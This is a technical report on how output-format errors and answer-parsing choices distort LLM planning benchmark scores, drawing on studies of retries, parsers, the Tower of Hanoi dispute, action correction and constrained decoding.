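Many programs catch the error and ask again. This works when the failure was random, but is less useful when the model consistently makes the same mistake, as GPT-4o did in the maths experiment. Galeone and colleagues ran it at temperature 0, which makes the software pick the most probable token each time, so the same prompt would very likely have produced another fence. Retrying did seem to help in the olympiad challenge, where Sánchez and colleagues compared runs with and without retry or reformatting loops within 14 teams and found that the loops added 1.4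 points on average.

A retry also gives the model another attempt at the planning problem. If a benchmark retries only when a reply is badly formatted, a model that often breaks the format gets extra chances to find the right plan.

Other programs skip the reply or insert a default value, either of which can hide the failure. If the software replaces an unreadable plan with an empty list, a validator executes no actions, finds that A is not on B, and reports that the plan misses the goal. This looks like a planning error, even though the model may have written a correct plan inside a code fence.

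### Silent misreading

A parser that accepts the reply but extracts the wrong value is more dangerous than one that crashes, because people at least notice a crash.

The parser described earlier, which takes the first number in a reply, would return 3 for "With 3 blocks, 6 actions are needed." Because 3 is a plausible length for a small plan, a check for an integer between 1 and 20 would not catch the error. The solution also has 3 whole moves, so a developer who looks at the output might think 3 was a correct count of moves instead of actions.

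Suppose the program then reserves time for three robot actions. The robot lifts C off A, puts C on the table and picks up B. Time runs out while it is still holding B, with nothing stacked. The developer sees a failed task and no error message, and would naturally conclude that the model underestimated the length of the plan.

Taking the last number instead would give the right answer for this reply, but would return 3 again from "6 actions are needed to stack the 3 blocks". Some parsers delete everything that isn't a digit, which turns the original sentence into 36. On Grok's reply in the GitKraken test, that rule would return 163591, because the explanation includes a commit's identifying code, 635fda9, and ends with another 1.

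A strict parser that accepts only a lone integer rejects all of these replies, including those a person would easily understand, but it never extracts the number of blocks as the number of actions. A more lenient parser discards fewer correct answers but is more likely to extract a wrong one. The right balance depends on what the program does next, since repeating a rejected request can be easy, while sending a wrong number to a robot may have serious consequences.

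JSON parsing can also corrupt a reply without raising an error. In a JSON string, `\t` means a tab and `\f` means a form feed, a page-break character. If a model writes the LaTeX command `\times` with a single backslash, a standard parser accepts it and returns a tab followed by `imes`. It turns `\frac` into a form feed followed by `rac`. But `\sqrt` causes an error, because `\s` isn't a valid code.

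The model can also put the wrong value in the field. Galeone and colleagues found replies in which the model reached the right number in the `reasoning` field but put a different one in the `answer` field. After their prompt rewriting had removed most format errors, a judge model attributed 1.5% to 1.8% of the remaining failures to this mismatch. The object is valid and parses correctly, so only a content check could find the problem.

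### The effect on benchmark scores

A benchmark's scores also depend on what its parser accepts. In the olympiad challenge, the scoring program compared answers with the official solutions by position, which made it very sensitive to extra lines. If it scored the three-block plan the same way, a reply that began "Here is the plan:" would push all six correct actions down one place, so none would match.

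Sánchez and colleagues scored each model's raw output, then scored it again after light extraction, which removed item labels, unpacked JSON written on one line and made similar repairs. They had developed the extraction script on an older set of puzzles. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine exact matches with partial credit for similar spelling.

| Model | Raw output | After extraction |
|---|---|---|
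| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 30.5 | 45.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2.5 | 10.6 |

Extraction changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Gemini 3.6 Flash on the raw output but lower after extraction. Sánchez and colleagues sent the two frontier models with the highest extracted scores, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, to the olympiad's human jury. If they had used the raw scores, they would have sent GPT-5.6 Sol instead of Gemini, which went on to earn the equivalent of a silver medal.

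The test had only 14 tasks, so a few misplaced lines can change a score substantially, and the exact size of these changes doesn't predict results on other benchmarks. The prompt also asked for an explanation after the answer, which gave models more chances to break the format than an answer-only prompt would. But even the strongest model in the test, Claude Opus 4.8, lost 14 points because of its layout.

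Smaller models had the same problem in the open part of the challenge, where teams had to run their systems on a single modest graphics card. Of the 46 teams, 34 wrote code to extract answers from replies. The top three teams prompted only for answers and put their effort into the parser. The winner scored 19.8 with the same model that scored 9.4 in the organisers' baseline, and Sánchez and colleagues attribute the gain to how the team generated and handled the output.

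In *MedVision*, Yao, Zong and colleagues (2025) measured the loss on a larger scale. They asked models that accept images to locate structures in medical scans, estimate tumour size, and measure angles and distances. The prompt required the final numbers inside a pair of answer tags, and a strict parser read only the text between the tags.

| Task | Replies the strict parser rejected | Still unread after recovery |
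|---|---|---|
| Locating structures | 7.8% | 1.4% |
| Tumour size | 18.3% | 5.5% |
| Angles and distances | 21.0% | 6.1% |

Most of the rejected replies contained a complete answer in a different format, such as "Answer:" or plain text. To recover these answers, Yao and colleagues used a second language model, Gemma 4 31B. It was given the reply but not the scan or the correct answer, so it could not favour replies that happened to be right. It had to quote the sentence containing the answer. A program then checked that the quotation appeared in the reply and took the numbers directly from the reply's text. The procedure never changed a value that the strict parser had already read. A developer could use the same design to recover plans, since it prevents the second model from supplying an action that the first one never wrote.

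A scoring program may fail to recognise an answer even after it has been extracted. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) separated the two problems in *BERT-as-a-Judge*. They ran 36 open models on 15 question-answering and maths benchmarks, telling the models to end each reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. A regular expression (a text-search pattern) extracted whatever followed those words, and another program compared it with the reference answer.

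A language model judged how many answers were actually right. On a sample that people also checked, its judgments matched theirs 97.5% of the time. The table gives some of the differences between the judge's scores and the automatic ones.

| Model | Type of task | Points lost in total | No answer extracted | Answer extracted but not matched | Average change in rank among 36 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
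| Llama 3 70B | Maths | 30.4 | 29.0 | 1.4 | Down 13.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Maths | 5.4 | 0.8 | 4.6 | Up 4.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | Multiple choice | 23.8 | 0.5 | 23.3 | Down 17.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | Multiple choice | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.7 | Up 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Finding answers in a passage | 28.7 | 0.0 | 28.7 | Down 2.1 |

Larger models usually followed the format better, but Llama 3 70B was an exception. The parser found no answer in more than 60% of the model's maths replies. This lowered its score by 29 points, so a little under half of those unread replies must have been correct. Some of the others may have been unfinished, because the researchers cut off every reply at 2,048 tokens and the answer was supposed to come last.

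For Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B, the parser almost always found something after "Final answer:". The failures came when that text was compared with the reference answer, often because the model had written more than the reference contained. In the planning example, `Final answer: 6 actions` passes the parser but doesn't match `6`. A benchmark can therefore report nearly perfect format compliance and still underestimate a model by more than 20 points.

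Repairing only the replies that a parser cannot read has a limited effect. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small model to judge whether an answer agrees with the reference. When they used it only on replies that the regular expression could not read, the share of correct verdicts on multiple-choice questions rose from 88.8% to 90.5%. When they used it on every reply, the share was 97.7%.

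Planning benchmarks are easier to score in one respect, because a validator can execute any correct plan and the reply does not have to match a reference word for word. However, every action must still be in a form the validator can read.

### Why leaving out unread replies distorts the result

Researchers sometimes calculate a score from the parsed replies alone, as Valmeekam and colleagues did at first. This keeps formatting mistakes, which tell us little about planning, from lowering the score, but it is fair only if the unparsed replies are about as likely to be right as the others. Refusals violate that condition because a model tends to refuse or explain itself when a problem is hard or the prompt leaves something out.

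Suppose a test has 60 easy planning problems and 40 hard ones. Model A answers all of them and gets 57 easy ones and 16 hard ones right, for a score of 73%. Model B also gets 57 of the easy ones right, but on 30 of the hard ones it outputs a paragraph about being unsure instead of a plan. It answers the other 10 and gets 4 right. If the researchers leave out those 30 replies, model B scores 61 out of 70, or 87%. Model B then appears to be the better planner, although it solved 12 fewer problems.

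The distortion can also go the other way, making fabrication look more common than it is. Suppose a researcher tests how often a model invents an answer by giving it 40 prompts that each omit a necessary fact. The model explains the problem in prose 30 times and invents a value 10 times, so its fabrication rate is 25%. But the parser can read only the 10 invented values, so a study that drops the other replies will report a rate of 100%. In Usman's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied in prose all 40 times, so dropping those replies would leave no data for calculating a rate.

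If `a` is the accuracy on parsed replies and `u` is the share that the parser could not read, the accuracy over all replies must lie in this range:

```
lowest:   a × (1 − u)        if every unread reply is wrong
highest:  a × (1 − u) + u    if every unread reply is right
```

In MedVision, the strict parser rejected 21% of replies for angles and distances. If a model scored 90% on the remaining replies, its accuracy on all of them could be anywhere from 71% to 92%. That range could easily be larger than the difference between two models.

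In Yao and colleagues' test of measuring angles on head X-rays, MiniMax-M3 gave a readable answer for only 48.6% of the images, even after recovery. Its average error on those was 17.9 degrees, slightly lower than the 19.7 degrees of GLM-4.6V, which gave a readable answer for 88.8%. Across all images, however, GLM-4.6V came within 10% of the correct angle for 20.9% and MiniMax-M3 for only 8.5%. Among readable answers alone, the figures are about 24% and 17%, so leaving out the unreadable replies would hide much of MiniMax-M3's disadvantage.

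Counting every unread reply as wrong avoids this problem but gives a justified refusal the same score as an invented plan. It is safer to report the share of unread replies next to the score and to count refusals separately, as Debnath and colleagues do.

### Small failure rates over many calls

A failure rate of 1% sounds harmless, and for a single question it usually is. But an agent that asks a model for one action at a time may need dozens of readable replies to finish a task. If each reply has the right format with probability `p`, and failures are independent of one another, the probability that all `n` replies do is:

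```
probability of no format failure = p^n
```

At 99% compliance, 50 calls give 0.99^50, or about 0.605. Four runs in ten contain at least one bad reply.

| Compliance per call | 10 calls | 50 calls | 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | below 0.01% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% |

In practice, format failures are rarely independent. A model may break the format only on certain kinds of problem, so that some runs have many failures and most have none. If average compliance is 99% and each run makes 50 calls, the share of runs with no failures can be anywhere from 50% to 99%. It is highest when all the failures fall in 1% of runs, which fail at every call, and lowest when no run has more than one failure, so that the failures are spread over half the runs.

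Whether one bad reply ruins the run depends on how the software handles it. If the program asks again once after each failure and the second attempt is independent of the first, the failure rate per call drops from 1% to 0.01%, and 99.5% of 50-call runs succeed. Retrying does not help when the failure is a fixed habit, such as GPT-4o's code fence.

Retries don't help with silent misreadings either, because the program doesn't detect an error. If a parser extracts the wrong number once in every thousand replies, about 5% of 50-call runs will contain a wrong value, and every later step will treat it as correct.

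## When a plan is marked wrong, is the fault in the format or in the planning?

For recent models, the fault is usually in the planning. The evidence comes mainly from benchmarks that record format errors separately, and many benchmarks don't. Some benchmarks use a program to correct the reply before checking it, so the score depends partly on how good the corrections are.

### From a reply to a score

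Most planning benchmarks go through the same steps:

1. The model writes a reply, which ends on its own or at a token limit.
2. A program looks for the plan in the reply, for example between two tags.
3. The program turns each line of the plan into an action that the validator recognises. Some programs correct misspelt actions at this point.
4. The validator executes the actions and checks the goal.
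5. The researchers combine the verdicts into a score. They have to decide how to count replies in which the program found no plan.

Format errors arise in the first three steps, but the researchers' choices determine how these errors affect the score. Suppose a model solves the three-block problem but writes `pickup B` instead of `pick-up B`. A benchmark that doesn't correct format errors counts the plan as a failure, one that corrects them counts it as a success, and one that drops malformed replies doesn't count it at all.

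### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player must move a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. All the other disks must be moved off the largest before it can move, and then moved back on top of it, so each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for 3 disks, 255 for 8, 1,023 for 10 and 32,767 for 15.

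In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested models that reason before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, each in increasing sizes. The Hanoi prompt required models to list every move in a format such as `moves = [[1, 0, 2], [2, 0, 1]]`, where the first entry moves disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2. A simulator executed the list and accepted any legal solution, even if it wasn't the shortest.

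The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks and soon reached zero. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models may face a fundamental limit on how hard a problem they can handle.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), whose first listed author is Anthropic's model Claude Opus, replied that the test was at fault. It argued that the lists of moves were too long for the models' token limits and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. It also reported that models did well on 15 disks when asked for a program that prints the moves.

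### Did the models run out of tokens?

The first version of the comment claimed that the Hanoi answers exceeded the token limits at the very sizes where the models failed. It assumed that the models had to write out the whole list again at every move, at about 5 tokens per move:

```
tokens ≈ 5 × (2^n − 1)²
```

For 8 disks this comes to about 325,000 tokens. The limit was 64,000 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 and, according to the comment, 100,000 for o3-mini. But the prompt required only one complete list in the answer and one for each candidate solution considered in the reasoning, not this repetition. DeepSeek-R1 also solved 18.2% of its 8-disk puzzles, which would have been impossible if the formula were right. The comment's formula also allows only 6 disks within 64,000 tokens, not the "7–8" stated in the comment.

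A revised version said only that the experiments "risk exceeding" the limits. Its corrected estimate left room for 12 or 13 disks, and it conceded that accuracy collapsed earlier than that. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, arrived at nearly the same ceiling by assuming 8 tokens per move. On that assumption, one complete list has these lengths:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens |
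|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,040 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8,184 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 32,760 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 65,528 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 262,136 |

A model that writes the list once while reasoning and again in its answer needs twice as many tokens, so even a 12-disk puzzle would take it just over the 64,000-token limit. The objection is therefore right about the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from a later version of their paper. But the objection doesn't explain the failures at 8 disks, where a model could write the list ten times and use only a third of its tokens.

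A model might also stop early even though it could solve the puzzle. Opus and Lawsen quote a reply from someone else's attempt to repeat the experiment, in which the model stopped and wrote that the pattern continued but the answer would be too long. A benchmark that checks only for a complete list can't distinguish this from an inability to solve the puzzle. But one quoted reply isn't enough to establish how often models did this.

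The position of the errors is better evidence. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with 10 disks, around move 100 of 1,023. These models had plenty of room left when they wrote an illegal move. They may still have stopped working out the moves and simply listed them, which would also fit the drop in reasoning.

### Puzzles with no solution

In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. When the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the original study included such cases and counted every reply to them as a failure. Opus and Lawsen compare this to penalising a program for correctly reporting that a problem can't be solved.

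This was a mistake in the benchmark, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. But the models were already failing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, and their first error came as early as move 4. Neither the token limit nor the unsolvable cases can explain these failures.

A reply that calls a puzzle impossible may also be right by accident. Khan and colleagues gave o4-mini solvable river-crossing puzzles and didn't let it run code. It solved only the trivial ones. It failed the rest, including one with five pairs and a three-person boat, and sometimes called them "logically impossible". The same answer would be correct for six pairs and the same boat, but it wouldn't show that the model had worked it out.

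Khan and colleagues let o4-mini write and run Python, and it solved a river-crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-person boat. Its first method failed when it simulated the crossings, so it switched to another. GPT-4o, with the same tools, used a faulty method and returned an invalid plan without detecting the error. Khan and colleagues conclude that the original experiment measured the lack of tools, not a limit on reasoning. But the failure without tools is still what matters to a developer whose prompt allows only a list of actions.

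### Writing the program or carrying it out

For the 15-disk test, Opus and Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution. They report "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, but give no percentage and say they couldn't afford enough trials for reliable statistics.

The result is plausible, because the standard program for this puzzle is only a few lines long and appears in many textbooks. But asking for a program also changes the test, because the model has to know the method but no longer has to carry out 255 moves without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues had already found that giving models the method didn't help them much with listing the moves.

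Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied this second ability directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the opening moves of a 10-disk solution, varying how many they requested. They numbered the disks in random order, so that a model couldn't recite a memorised list, and supplied a simple rule for choosing which disk to move. The model writes the move number in binary and finds the position of the last 1, counted from the right. Move 4, for example, is `100`, where the 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves.

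With the rule in front of them, the models had little left to work out, but their accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. Raju and Netrapalli attribute this to small errors in attention that build up until one of them changes a token. Their formula has two parameters. One is a noise rate r, and the other, q, is roughly the number of plausible ways to go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to this:

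```
accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))       c = number of moves
```

The next table compares this curve with the simpler assumption that every move has the same independent chance of error. The values are illustrative. The formula uses r = 0.0001 and the last column uses an error rate of 0.46% per move, so that the two agree at 100 moves.

| Moves | Accumulating errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
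| 25 | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

With accumulating errors, accuracy stays near 100% for short lists and then drops quickly. On a graph, the model seems to have reached a limit, although nothing in the formula changes at any particular length. The formula matched the results well on most of the eight tasks in the study, and the version with independent errors didn't. A good fit doesn't prove that attention is the cause, and the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. But the formula does show that accuracy can collapse without a sudden loss of reasoning ability.

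These errors aren't format errors in the sense of this report. Shojaee and colleagues' extraction program was fairly lenient. It accepted bracketed lists without the `moves =` label, removed comments and standardised how moves were written. They then excluded any reply that still didn't follow the requested format. The collapse therefore consists of readable lists containing illegal moves.

The exclusions may have distorted the scores, however, and the paper's description of the filter omits how many replies were removed. The target was 25 replies per puzzle size, which would make every score a multiple of 4%. DeepSeek-R1's results include 18.2% and 44.1%, so the number of replies behind each score must have varied.

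### Correcting actions before checking them

*LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) corrected malformed actions instead of dropping the replies. Its benchmark adds constraints to ordinary planning problems. In one example, the shortest route to a red ball takes 4 actions without constraints and 14 with three, one of which is that a green door must stay locked. The prompt asks for a shortest plan and specifies the format of each action.

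A program checks whether each action in the reply has that form and replaces any that doesn't with the action in the domain with the smallest edit distance from it. Edit distance is the number of single characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one string into the other. For example, `pickup B` is one insertion away from `pick-up B`. The replacement may not be possible at that point in the plan, since the validator checks its preconditions only afterwards.

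The table shows the percentage of plans that needed at least one such correction, for problems with 1, 5 and 10 constraints. BabyAI has rooms and doors, Logistics has parcels, Sokoban has boxes to push, and AlfWorld has household tasks.

| Domain | GPT-5 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 3 / 3 / 3 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 50 / 47 | 27 / 33 / 47 |
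| BabyAI | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 / 3 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 6 / 10 / 23 | 10 / 12 / 27 |
| Logistics | 3 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 3 | 0 / 3 / 3 | 3 / 7 / 10 | 33 / 42 / 60 |
| Sokoban | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 3 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 3 / 3 | 36 / 45 / 96 |
| AlfWorld | 0 / 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 3 | 70 / 78 / 81 | 6 / 0 / 0 | 15 / 33 / 39 |

GPT-5 almost never deviated from the required format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet deviated in every setting, and in Sokoban with 10 constraints nearly all of its plans needed correction. Each percentage is based on about 30 plans, so 3% means a single plan.

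The text of the paper doesn't match the table for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mantenoglou and colleagues write that its plans had the right format in almost all cases, and name DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the models that often deviated. But the table shows format error rates of 70% to 81% for Gemini in AlfWorld, and a simple average over all 15 settings is about 16% for Gemini and 11% for DeepSeek-R1. Either the statement in the text doesn't account for AlfWorld or the table contains an error, and the paper gives no way to tell which. If the table is right, Gemini probably wrote one common household action in the wrong format, since it made almost no format errors elsewhere.

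Claude's deviations became more common in every domain as constraints were added. This fits the earlier suggestion that models break format more often on harder problems. But part of the increase may come from longer plans, since the table counts plans, not actions, and a longer plan has more actions that could go wrong.

### What a correction can hide

The correction works well for a missing hyphen, but it compares spelling, not meaning. Suppose a model solves the three-block problem but writes the fourth action as `put B on C`, which is equivalent to `stack B C`. The correction changes it to `put-down C`, the nearest of the 18 possible actions by edit distance, at 4 changes compared with 7 for `stack B C`. The validator then rejects the plan because the hand is holding B, not C. The benchmark records a failed precondition even though the model planned correctly.

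The opposite can happen with an invented object. Suppose the last action is `stack A D`, but there is no block D. Both `stack A B` and `stack A C` are one change away, and a program that takes the first in alphabetical order turns the reply into the correct six-action plan, which gets full marks.

Corrections can lower a score as well as raise it, and the overall score doesn't show which happened more often. Mantenoglou and colleagues deserve credit for publishing how often their program corrected a plan, which few benchmarks do, but they don't report how many corrected plans passed. So for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Sokoban, where 96% of plans needed correction at 10 constraints, we can't separate the model's planning from the program's guesses.

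The results for o3 don't have this problem. In Blocksworld, it found a shortest plan for 76% of problems with one constraint, 26% with five and none with ten. None of its plans at those three levels needed corrections to their format, so all of its failures there were planning failures.

### When a language model marks the plans

In *LEXICON*, a single misspelt action was enough to flag a plan. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a language model to mark the replies, finds far fewer format errors. It contains 467 practical problems written in plain language, such as staff rosters, delivery routes and hiring plans. Each problem has a checklist of requirements, and GPT-oss-120b judges which ones a reply meets.

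The best model, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, met every requirement on 63% of the problems. It met 92% of the individual requirements on average, so many of its failed plans were nearly right. Zhao and colleagues sorted the failed replies of 11 models, excluding refusals and blank replies, into five types, with each reply assigned to only one type. The table shows five of the models.

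| Model | Wrong calculation or assignment | Omitted constraint | Lost track of state | Missing explanation | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest setting) | 65.5% | 15.1% | 11.3% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.9% | 19.9% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.0% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2% | 11.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.5% | 4.2% | 6.3% | 5.1% | 0.9% |

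Across all 11 models, format errors accounted for 0.7% to 3.4% of these failures, and wrong calculation or assignment for 60.9% to 83.5%. GPT-5.4 had the largest share of format errors, but 3.4% of its roughly 172 failures is only about 6 replies. Weaker models can make more format errors and still have a smaller share, because they failed many more problems for other reasons.

Two of these models were also in the *LEXICON* table, where Gemini 2.5 Pro deviated in most of its AlfWorld plans and DeepSeek-R1 in about half of its Blocksworld plans with five or more constraints. The difference is probably due to how the replies are read. A language model can interpret `put B on C` and can accept a greeting or a code fence unless the checklist forbids it. A low share of format errors in *PlanningBench* therefore doesn't mean that a strict parser could read the replies.

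The figures also depend on how replies were sorted. A reply with both a broken table and a wrong total gets only one label, and leaving out blank replies removes some of the most obvious format failures. The "missing explanation" type could also count as a format error, since it covers replies that left out a required part. Format errors and missing explanations together come to 5.9% to 11.9%, still far below the share of wrong calculations.

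### Scores that format errors can only lower

Corrêa and colleagues ended their prompt with an instruction to provide only the plan between two tags, using the domain's own action names. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a task counted as solved only if the standard validator VAL accepted the plan.

Under these rules, a format error can only lower a model's score. Gemini 3.1 Pro was credited with solving 245 of 360 tasks, against 234 for the best conventional planner, but it may also have found valid plans for some of the other 115 and written them in a form that VAL couldn't read. The paper doesn't separate format failures from planning failures.

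The results by domain suggest that most of the failures were in planning. Each of the eight domains had 45 tasks, and the format instructions were the same in all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks about collecting spanners and 44 about making sandwiches, but only 16 about planetary rovers and 15 in Sokoban. A tendency to add wrapper text would probably have affected every domain. Plan length doesn't explain the pattern well either. The longest plan that one of the conventional planners found was 1,194 steps for both Blocksworld and the rovers, but Gemini solved 34 Blocksworld tasks and only 16 rover tasks.

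Newer models can also write much longer error-free lists than the models in the Hanoi study could. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator task. The GPT-5 test didn't include Hanoi, so it doesn't directly repeat the experiment, but the result makes a general limit of one or two hundred moves hard to believe.

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced all the names in the tasks with random strings. This doesn't change the planning problem, and the conventional planners' results stayed the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 245 to 231, GPT-5 from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93. Some of these losses could be vocabulary errors, such as a mistyped random string or a familiar action name used by habit. Others could be planning errors by a model that relied on the meaning of the names.

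Debnath and colleagues ran a similar test, and their results have the same ambiguity. As they renamed more of the terms in 40 Blocksworld problems, the share that Qwen 2.5-72B solved fell from 67.5% to 40%. The model never refused to answer. They attribute the fall to "malformed and inapplicable actions", which groups format errors with planning errors. Their validator checks for the two separately, so they could have reported how much each contributed.

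### How to report the two kinds of failure

These studies treat malformed replies in five different ways:

| Study | Reply or action in the wrong form | Does the study report format errors separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | Standardised if possible, otherwise left out | No |
| Mantenoglou and colleagues | Replaced by the nearest action | Yes, as a share of plans |
| Zhao and colleagues | Left to a judge model | Yes, as a share of classified failures |
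| Corrêa and colleagues | Counted as unsolved | No |
| Debnath and colleagues | Counted as a planning failure | No, except for refusals |

A benchmark could make its results much clearer by scoring each reply twice, once exactly as the model wrote it and once after correction. Suppose it does this for 100 replies:

| | Valid plan | Invalid plan |
|---|---|---|
| In the requested form | 60 | 22 |
| Readable only after correction | 8 | 5 |

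The other 5 replies contain no readable plan. The strict score is 60% and the lenient score is 68%, so format errors lower the model's score by 8 points. Planning errors account for 27 failures, 5 of which also had the wrong format. If the benchmark recorded only the first error in each reply, it would count the 5 replies with both errors as format failures and underestimate the planning errors.

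The 5 unreadable replies need separate categories, because a reply that reached the token limit, a refusal and a blank reply have different causes. Most services report whether a reply ended on its own or at the limit, so a benchmark can record this automatically. That record would have settled much of the argument about tokens in the Hanoi dispute.

For invalid plans, the validator can also report the step at which it stopped and the reason. An unknown block, a failed precondition and an unmet goal indicate different kinds of error, and the position of the first error shows whether the plan's length could have caused it. The benchmark's designers should also confirm that every problem has a solution, either by running a conventional planner or by finding a proof.

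Corrections should be as limited as possible. One reasonable rule is to accept a correction only if a single action is nearest and the object names stay the same. This rule would still correct `pickup B` to `pick-up B`. It would reject changing `stack A D` to `stack A B`, which replaces an invented block with a real one, and changing `put B on C` to `put-down C`, which drops a block from the action.

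## How does constrained decoding force a format?

Constrained decoding blocks malformed actions as the model generates its answer, so a program doesn't have to correct an output like `put B on C` afterwards by guessing which valid action it corresponds to.

### The algorithm

Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, describe the procedure behind Outlines, an open-source library for constrained decoding. Other engines follow the same basic loop:

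1. Before the model starts, the software compiles the required format into an automaton or a grammar. An automaton is a set of states, with rules for moving between them as characters arrive.
2. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
3. The software finds the tokens that the format allows in the current state. It allows a token if the text so far, plus that token, could still grow into a complete valid output.
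4. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
5. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
6. It picks a token, moves the automaton to its new state and returns to step 2. It allows the end marker only when the output is complete.

Steps 4 and 5 are called masking. If `p` is the model's probability for a token and `q` is the probability after masking, then:

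```
q(v) = p(v) / Z     if the format allows token v here
q(v) = 0            if it doesn't

Z = the sum of p(w) over all allowed tokens w
```

Suppose the number prompt describes the three-block problem and the format allows only an integer. With invented probabilities for the first token, masking does this:

| Token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| `To` | 0.55 | 0 |
| `The` | 0.25 | 0 |
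| `6` | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| `3` | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| `5` | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.20, so the probability of `6` rises from 0.12 to 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60. The reply is now certain to start with a digit, but the model is no better at counting. `6` is still 2.4 times as likely as `3`, as it was before masking. The mask also removed the 80% of probability on `To` and `The`, which would have started an explanation or some working, and this may affect accuracy.

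After `6`, the format allows another digit or the end marker, but not ` actions`. Blocking a token here can change the number. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, give the hypothetical example of a model about to write `89,000`. If the mask blocks the comma, the model may continue with zeros and produce `890000`.

### Why nested JSON needs a stack

The regular expression `[1-9][0-9]*` describes a positive integer as one digit from 1 to 9, followed by any number of digits. Software can turn a pattern like this into a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and no other memory. This pattern needs only two states, one before the first digit and one after it.

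A finite automaton can also enforce the list prompt's format if the schema lists the 18 possible actions. Every valid reply is one object containing one list of strings, so the brackets always nest to the same depth.

A finite automaton cannot enforce a format whose nesting depth has no limit, such as a plan in which each step can contain a smaller plan. For example, an automaton with ten states must reach the same state after at least two of the eleven texts that consist of 0 to 10 opening brackets. It then allows the same continuations after both, although they need different numbers of closing brackets.

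A pushdown automaton solves this by adding a stack, which is a list that the software changes only at the top. The software adds an item for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket, so the stack always shows which brackets are still open. The corresponding set of rules is a context-free grammar, in which a rule can refer to itself.

OpenAI converts each schema into a context-free grammar for this reason, according to its *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024). The example given there is a schema for a web page in which every element can contain further elements. The article adds that the choice makes no practical difference for very simple schemas, which would include the one for the list prompt.

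### Tokens that cross boundaries

Formats are written in characters, while models write tokens. *SGLang* (2023), a paper about a system for running language models, points out that characters and tokens don't correspond one to one. A single token such as `"]}` can close a string, a list and an object at once, while the word `unstack` may take two tokens, `un` and `stack`.

The software therefore has to run each candidate token through the automaton one character at a time. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines the allowed tokens as those that leave the automaton in a "live" state, from which a complete output is still possible. For example, if the model has written `"p` at the start of an action, and both `pick-up` and `put-down` are still possible, the software allows `ick` and `ut-down` but blocks `lace`.

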